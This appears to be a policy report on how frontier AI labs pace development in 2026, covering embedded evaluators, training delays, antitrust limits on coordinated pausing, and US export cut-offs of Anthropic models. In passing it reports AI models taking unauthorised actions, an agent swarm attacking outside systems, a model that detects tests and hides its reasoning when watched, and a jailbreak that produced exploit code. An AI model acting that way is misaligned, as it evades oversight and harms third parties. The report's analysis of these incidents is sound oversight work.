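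The number of signatures later passed 1,300, according to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* by Fist and Khan at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted official messages of support. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". This support committed neither company to anything, but the signatures showed that worry about the race was widespread among the people taking part in it.

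Anthropic did slow some of its work that summer, after reporting two incidents in late July, including one in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had already disclosed a pause of its own. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the pauses affected some training environments while Anthropic installed real-time monitoring and strengthened the sealed-off systems in which its models practise. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features. Anthropic announced the slowdown only after the fact, so rivals had no chance to match it.

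On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive set out a wider plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei gave two reasons for urgency: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of the AI model host Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

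He argued that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. Current models do show it, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
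2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, which was a change from June. Amodei chose this step because no company will believe that another is holding back unless somebody inside can confirm it. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

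Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk of xAI answered "Dario is right" but promised nothing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Chinese state media saw it as an attempt at containment.

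Two days later Altman added that OpenAI had begun to write safety cases, documented arguments that a system is safe enough, before large runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Pacing meant accepting slower progress than was possible, he wrote, but not stopping, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. At the end of September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

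### Letting the evaluators in

Both companies had promised outsiders employee-level access, and both then tried to limit what the outsiders could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report of 15 October, describes Anthropic's arrangement with six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what the company removed.

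Anthropic is building three access tiers for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The top tier, which METR is in, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, and may move up later.

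OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November, giving them "some of the same internal resources" as its own researchers, depending on the evaluation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training gave models a reason to work secretly against their developers, whether tests brought out such behaviour, whether it happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI's monitors would notice the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but cannot demand them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

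Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of continuing employee-level access, because it is a temporary project with access chosen for each question. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting the White House accord and did not mention the September promise. The two companies differ less than this suggests, since Anthropic also withholds its architecture, and all but one of its evaluators have limited access. In December Mowshowitz concluded that the commitment "has not entirely survived contact with reality" at either company, mainly because evaluators who see everything also see trade secrets.

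### The November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

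*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement and a check on the pace of capabilities. Regulators could block a model if they judged its risks unacceptable. Anthropic adopted some of these ideas immediately. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment (making models act as people intend) is exempt.

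The company has described some of the work it did during the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

OpenAI replied within hours. Its leaders proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, to be loosened as safety techniques and human capabilities improved. Before passing each agreed threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards, starting with proof that people could still monitor its models. The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI published its own models' scores over time and disclosed that in September it had paused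 training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

Companies don't yet measure perplexity in the same way, so it is not yet a convenient unit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between developers and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report. OpenAI calculated the published scores on its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. It also did not explain how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

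The promises have reached very different stages.

| Promise | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators with employee-like access (September) | Largely kept for METR, with some information off limits; other evaluators have less access |
| OpenAI: the same (September) | Partly kept: four assessors with access chosen for each evaluation |
| Anthropic: no pretraining of the next model before January (November) | Under way, on the company's word |
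| Anthropic: 14 days before each new frontier model helps with capabilities research (November) | No outside confirmation so far |
| OpenAI: shared thresholds and limits on superintelligence (November) | A proposal, with no other developer bound by it |
| Agreed limits on progress among democratic countries' developers (September) | No agreement |

### What the delay cost

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the six-week training delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of lost work would equal about twelve weeks at the earlier pace.

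A loss of that size would matter to Anthropic's position in the market, since a developer that starts one training run late can lose sales or prestige in the spring. But the delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities if the developer's researchers keep running smaller experiments and its rivals keep training. Better protection against theft of the weights would still be worthwhile, even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

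Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues against taking the announcement at face value. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before the announcement. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and nobody outside will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic still released the products that earn money, including Fable 5.2 ten days before the listing. It had disclosed the delay in its October share prospectus as a risk that could slow its progress and reduce its revenue, but after the listing it presented the same decision as leadership on safety. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, although funds that track MSCI's stock indexes also had to buy them that day.

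The prospectus is also the best evidence against the charge that the delay was invented. False statements to investors carry legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. The company had also made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year by holding back Mythos for about four months. Amodei wrote in October that this probably gave up a significant part of its lead.

Another reply is that profit is part of Amodei's plan for a "race to the top", in which a developer that behaves responsibly attracts better staff and more customers until others copy it. If that works, a rising share price gives rivals a reason to adopt the same practice. But the prospect of profit also makes the practice a poor signal of sincerity, because an insincere company would copy it too.

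Suppose observers think there is a 50% chance that Anthropic would sacrifice part of its lead for safety. A company that would do so announces a delay 80% of the time. One that wouldn't announces it 60% of the time, because its share price may rise and nobody can measure the sacrifice. The announcement would then raise observers' confidence only from 50% to 57%. If an evaluator inside the company confirmed the original plan, the new date and the work done in between, an insincere company might make the announcement only 20% of the time, and confidence would rise to 80%. METR already has people in Anthropic's offices, so Anthropic would give up little beyond some secrecy about its schedule.

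OpenAI's pause raises similar doubts. It was probably expensive, and 80,000 Hours calls it admirable. But testers found that the model concerned, GPT-6 Astra, could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it recorded less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause doesn't show that OpenAI would have held the model back if its safety had remained in question.

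### The antitrust obstacle

The most valuable promise would be mutual, with each developer delaying on condition that the others do. American law makes this difficult. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal regardless of its effects. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed not to train larger models for six months, customers could argue that they were withholding better products.

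A good motive may not protect developers who agree to delay together. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court answered that competitors could not defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Developers who defended a joint delay by arguing that their race was dangerous would be making a similar claim. Courts are more tolerant of common safety standards, and usually weigh their benefits against the harm to competition.

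This explains why Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and why Anthropic had asked for a "lawful" mechanism in the statement that Axios quoted. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The two positions are compatible, because Altman was discussing what each company can do without a competitor's agreement, such as writing safety cases and admitting auditors. A common perplexity threshold is harder to classify, since it is a safety standard but would also limit the quality of each company's products.

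Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favorable letter would give them some protection from the department but would not prevent customers from suing. Congress could grant an exemption or, as Amodei proposed in November, require every developer to take the same precautions. Companies obeying such a law would not be making an agreement with their rivals or trusting them to act voluntarily, but the government would need to be able to catch violators.

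Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett analysed these choices in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), written when large language models were much weaker. In their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and tells the others, who pause related work. All the developers then study the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

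Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- They sign an agreement to pause.
- They all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- The law requires them to run the tests and pause.

Antitrust law is the main legal obstacle to the versions that rely on agreements between competitors. The voluntary version avoids most of that problem but leaves each developer free to continue training. The shared auditor would solve the problem that Altman and other OpenAI leaders complained of in November, because one organisation would know how every developer applied the standard. METR and Apollo already work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but under separate agreements, and neither organisation can halt a developer's training.

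Coordinated pausing would reverse the effect of the clauses in today's safety policies. OpenAI's clause gives it a reason to relax its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model, whereas Alaga and Schuett's scheme would give every developer a reason to stop when a dangerous model is discovered. However, the scheme would also give developers a motive not to find danger, since the company that reported it would halt its own work. Independent tests would reduce that temptation, but they would still face the difficulty that Astra's testers met, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will not trigger the pause.

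## What happens when access is withdrawn

In their 2026 pauses, developers mostly held back models that customers did not yet have, but in June the US government took away two that people were already using.

### The June 2026 cut-off

According to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, the organisations that Anthropic added to Project Glasswing on 2 June came from countries friendly to the United States, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic was still offering Mythos Preview at that point.

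Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Mythos 5 that day. This is wrong about ENISA. Mythos 5 came out only on 9 June, and according to Pulcini in *Cybersicurezza*, an ENISA spokesperson said a day later that the agency had not yet used Mythos at all. Anthropic had offered access to the European Commission on 31 May, but the two sides had not agreed on terms. The American order therefore interrupted ENISA's negotiations for access.

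The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and took effect at once. It required the company to get a licence before exporting Mythos 5 or Fable 5, or letting any foreign national use them, including foreigners on its own staff in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers. Access came back in stages.

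| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small group of vetted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign employees |
| 1 July | The general public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, while talks about other partners continued |

Foreign users of Fable 5 lost access for less than three weeks. Foreign institutions that wanted Mythos were without it for longer, because the end of the licence requirement did not restore their access. ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer, and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

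Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified flaws in software and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

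In its first reply, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass method was to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if the government recalled models for such a minor bypass.

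Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and outsiders cannot repeat its tests without the Amazon report. The government can also argue that a harmless bypass may lead to a harmful one, and that nobody knows how far it extends three days after a launch. Those concerns would be a good reason to suspend the model for everyone until engineers had investigated, but they are a poor reason to ban users by nationality. An American criminal could use the same bypass, while the order barred Canadian hospitals and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

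Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited "significant progress" and listed the organisations that could use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

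When Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its models, dedicated staff and computing capacity for their research. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* also quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who called extensive safety testing a reasonable idea but disliked "the government picking the customers". Four weeks before the controls were lifted, Executive Order 14409 had made such cooperation voluntary.

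### A letter in place of a rule

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it needs a licence for a particular export. Its terms were not public until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Lutnick cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The regulation names specific countries, so it is an odd basis for a ban on every foreign national.

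It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. BIS advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests the sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

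Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as an export, but only if it reveals the technology itself. Fable's users never see its weights or source code. The government's best counterargument is distillation, because a rival that collects enough of Fable's answers can train its own model on them. The Harvard essay responds that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the executable version of an ordinary program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

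Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may see no reason to decide the case.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House, and S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler denied the order was based on a phone call. Asked how the government would get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

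OpenAI's deference over the GPT-5.6 preview suggests that the warning worked. But the order tried to influence others by punishing foreign users of Fable, who had broken no condition and could not get the model back by behaving better.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. When a Republican asked a similar question, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". BIS could have published a rule, however. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it could list them in an existing temporary control category. BIS's November rule on chip rentals was public and included a grace period.

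### The dispute over British testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The institute's work depends on the trust of developers, who share unreleased models voluntarily.

In September Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said that only certain American organisations could use the model. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). De Zoete added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

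Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official who said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". British testers had worked on both Fable 5 and Astra before release, so either the policy was new or officials had not applied it consistently.

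The official's stated aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, which would require only a delay, not a permanent refusal. But outside testers often get less than a week with a model before launch, so even a short delay could mean the institute was still testing the model after it went on sale.

The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week arguing that the institute should lead international work on AI safety. The British government played down the request and said it was still working closely with Washington and the developers, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

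In October the White House reversed its ban on the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Britain did not visibly soften its policy in return. The next day Narayan was due to say that developers could not be left to regulate themselves, and to announce stricter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches.

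Quiet diplomacy suited Britain, which has a well-known testing institute and a minister who could get a hearing. A country without either would learn little from the episode about how to regain access, because Washington published neither the original request nor any criteria for lifting it.

### What allies said and what they paid for

Allies objected quickly in June. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and urged swift measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The Commission's spokesman warned against discrimination towards partners. Neither statement included a sum of money.

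In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, European researchers agreed that the cut-off was a warning but differed on how to respond. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", a joint investment in models, chips and energy-efficient computing. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thought Europe needed several developers of its own because companies might stop publishing open models. Jonas Geiping, also in Tübingen, said Europe lacked large data centres and electricity, and thought France's Mistral had fallen far behind.

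Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute did not believe that Europe could compete. He proposed securing access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade. This is cheaper and faster than building a model, but a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, when the US government stopped the company from serving foreign customers it wanted to serve. Such a contract would have to bind Washington as well, or give Europe something it could withhold if Washington broke it.

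Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue for a multinational model similar to the bridge-power proposal. They say a country such as Sweden must now either adopt foreign AI and depend on whoever controls it, or limit its use and fall behind. In a partnership, Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers while others contributed chips or data. New techniques let data centres in different countries work on the same training run, so members would not need one enormous site.

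They admit that this does not create any chips. Europe has about a tenth as much AI computing power as the United States, and they expect a large gap to remain through 2030. Nobody has yet demonstrated the newest techniques on the largest models. Their better argument is about safety. Mythos 5 behaved alarmingly in security tests that summer, and even a customer with guaranteed access has no say in how a developer trains its models. That is a reason to want a vote, but it doesn't show that Europe could produce a model good enough to replace the one it lost.

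The European Commission announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories" in February 2025, 16 months before the cut-off, so that money cannot be a response to it. A later budget would be evidence of a response only if it added to existing plans, and a signed contract for chips or electricity would be better evidence. The clearest purchase was, in effect, of American technology, since the Commission kept negotiating for Mythos through the summer and accepted it when it came. Britain also planned in October to use frontier AI to protect government departments from cyberattack, which will probably mean relying more on American developers.

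The Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had no special protection in 2026. The June order covered citizens of the other four members, and the September request concerned Britain's own testers. Some allies might still hope for priority through the group, which Washington could grant more easily than a wider scheme because the five governments already handle one another's secrets. But a Five Eyes tier would exclude every EU member, Japan and South Korea, much as the AI Diffusion Rule put many friendly countries in its middle group.

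### Did the cut-off push users towards Chinese models?

Chinese open-weight models were an obvious alternative, since Washington can't switch them off, but their rise began well before June 2026. DeepSeek's R1 attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. Later that year, researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones in downloads of new open models, with about 17% of the total against 16%. Singapore's national AI programme adopted Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025. These users had other reasons for choosing Chinese models, such as price and the freedom to adapt a model to their own languages.

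The cut-off could still have sped up a trend that was already under way. Comparing downloads before and after June would not settle this, because Moonshot AI introduced its strong Kimi K3 model in July and would have won new users anyway. Comparing foreign users with American ones would help somewhat, since both could get the new Chinese models but only foreigners had lost access because of their nationality. This comparison would be imperfect, because Americans also lost Fable 5 and might have hedged too.

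The effect on everyday use was probably modest, because Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's remained available during the 18 days, and most customers could switch to those more easily than to a Chinese model. The effect on backup plans may be larger. A cyber agency that keeps an open model ready in case of another order may download it once and hardly use it, so neither download nor usage figures would show how much its thinking had changed.

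### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey, one of the paying partners in the F-35 programme, planned to buy about 100 of the aircraft. In 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared that Russia could use the system's radar to learn how to detect the F-35.

The United States warned Turkey repeatedly before removing it from the F-35 programme. Congress had passed a law requiring sanctions on large buyers of Russian arms shortly before Turkey announced its contract for the S-400 air defence system. American officials offered Turkey the Patriot system instead, and in June 2019 they set a deadline of 31 July to give up the S-400. The first parts arrived from Russia on 12 July, and the White House announced Turkey's removal five days later. Turkish officials argued that the partners' agreement did not allow Washington to expel a member, but they had known that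 accepting the S-400 would mean losing the aircraft.

The threat of removal from the F-35 program did not stop Turkey from acquiring Russia's S-400 air defense system. Turkey test-fired the system in 2020 and still had it at the end of 2025. It may have doubted the warnings at first, or valued its independence from Washington more than the aircraft. Removing Turkey was also costly for the United States. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the F-35, and the Pentagon expected to spend over $500 million moving the work elsewhere.

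Turkey put more effort into its own fighter, the KAAN, which it had begun planning before the dispute. The aircraft first flew in February 2024 with American engines. Turkey also asked for new American F-16s and in October 2025 ordered 20 Eurofighter Typhoons through Britain. These steps gave it more suppliers, but it still depended on the United States, which had expelled it from the F-35 program.

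### Britain and Galileo

Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system. Anyone can use its open signal, but only authorised government users, such as armed forces and the police, may use an encrypted signal that is harder to jam or fake. Rules the EU adopted in 2011, while Britain was a member, allow non-members to use the encrypted signal only under special agreements with the EU.

Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo and wanted to keep a full role after Brexit. In 2018 the EU said it could negotiate Britain's use of the signal, but British companies could no longer help build Galileo's most sensitive security parts. The British government rejected this arrangement because it did not want its armed forces to depend on a system whose security it could not check. In this report's terms, Britain had left a membership-style tier and refused a partnership-style one.

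The EU had not designed the rule to influence Britain, and the rule did not bring Britain back. The British government budgeted £92 million to study building its own satellite system, which it expected to cost £3 billion to £5 billion. It cancelled the project in September 2020 and looked for cheaper options. British forces continued to use the encrypted signal from America's GPS, so losing access to the EU's system left Britain more dependent on the United States.

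Britain could plan for losing access, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers had no notice. The 2011 rule set out what leaving would mean, and Britain had more than four years between the referendum and the end of its transition period.

### How a withdrawal affects later offers

The power to withdraw can deter misuse, because a recipient that values its access has something to lose. Suppose access is worth 10 to Country B, and passing the model to someone else would bring B a gain of 4. If the provider catches and cuts off offenders 70% of the time, misuse costs B 7 on average, so B behaves. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the provider will cut B off anyway, for reasons that have nothing to do with B's conduct. Misuse then costs B only 3.5, because half the time it would have lost access regardless, and cheating becomes worthwhile. In general, misuse doesn't pay as long as

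(1 − a) × m × V > g

where a is the chance of an unrelated cut-off, m the chance that misuse leads to one, V the value of access and g the gain from misuse. Arbitrary withdrawals raise a, so they weaken the deterrent that they are supposed to demonstrate.

Withdrawing access from one country also affects how much other recipients trust the provider. In the earlier example, 54 of every 100 providers made B the costly offer, and 36 of those 54 were trustworthy, so B was 67% confident that its provider was trustworthy. Suppose B then sees its provider cut off a neighbouring country without explanation, and that trustworthy providers do this 10% of the time and untrustworthy ones 30%. On average, 3.6 of the 36 trustworthy providers and 5.4 of the 18 untrustworthy ones would do this, so B's confidence falls to 40%. That is below the 55% B needs, so B should now decline an offer it would have accepted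 before, even though the provider has done nothing to B.

If the neighbour had broken a published rule, both kinds of provider would probably have enforced it. B would have learned nothing, and its confidence would stay at 67%. A trustworthy government may also have secret reasons for a sudden withdrawal. If trustworthy providers acted without explanation 20% of the time, B's confidence would fall only to 57%, just enough for B to accept. An independent body that could see the secret evidence and confirm it existed would let a provider keep its sources hidden without looking like a bully.

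Turkey's expulsion from the F-35 programme is a partial test of whether withdrawing access deters other buyers. Poland signed its contract within seven months of the expulsion, and Finland, Switzerland, Germany, the Czech Republic, Greece and Romania followed. Greece did so even though it owned an older Russian air-defence system, the S-300. These buyers could see that Turkey had ignored specific warnings, and they had no plans to do the same. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also increased demand for modern fighters, so the sales do not prove that the expulsion did no harm.

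Washington gave allies a more worrying example in March 2025, when it suspended arms deliveries and intelligence to Ukraine for about a week to push it towards peace talks. Portugal's defence minister questioned whether the country should buy F-35s from such an unpredictable ally, and Canada began a review of its order. But doubts about a provider matter less when the alternatives are worse. Denmark ordered 16 more F-35s that October, despite its dispute with Washington over Greenland.

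The allies behaved similarly over AI. The EU and Germany joined Pax Silica during the ban. In September ENISA accepted a model that Washington had kept from foreigners in June. Britain lobbied to regain access for its testers and did not turn to another provider. These choices don't rule out that the cut-off lowered the value of American offers, because an offer can lose much of its value and still be the best one available.

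At 40% confidence, B should still accept if it has the open-weight backup, but it would expect to gain only 0.4, compared with 2.7 without a backup before the provider cut off its neighbour. A government in that position would stay in the scheme but keep its hospitals off the provider's model, or sign only short contracts. Allies' purchasing contracts would be better evidence of whether they are doing this than their declarations, because joining Pax Silica demanded little of the EU and did not require it to rely on an American model.
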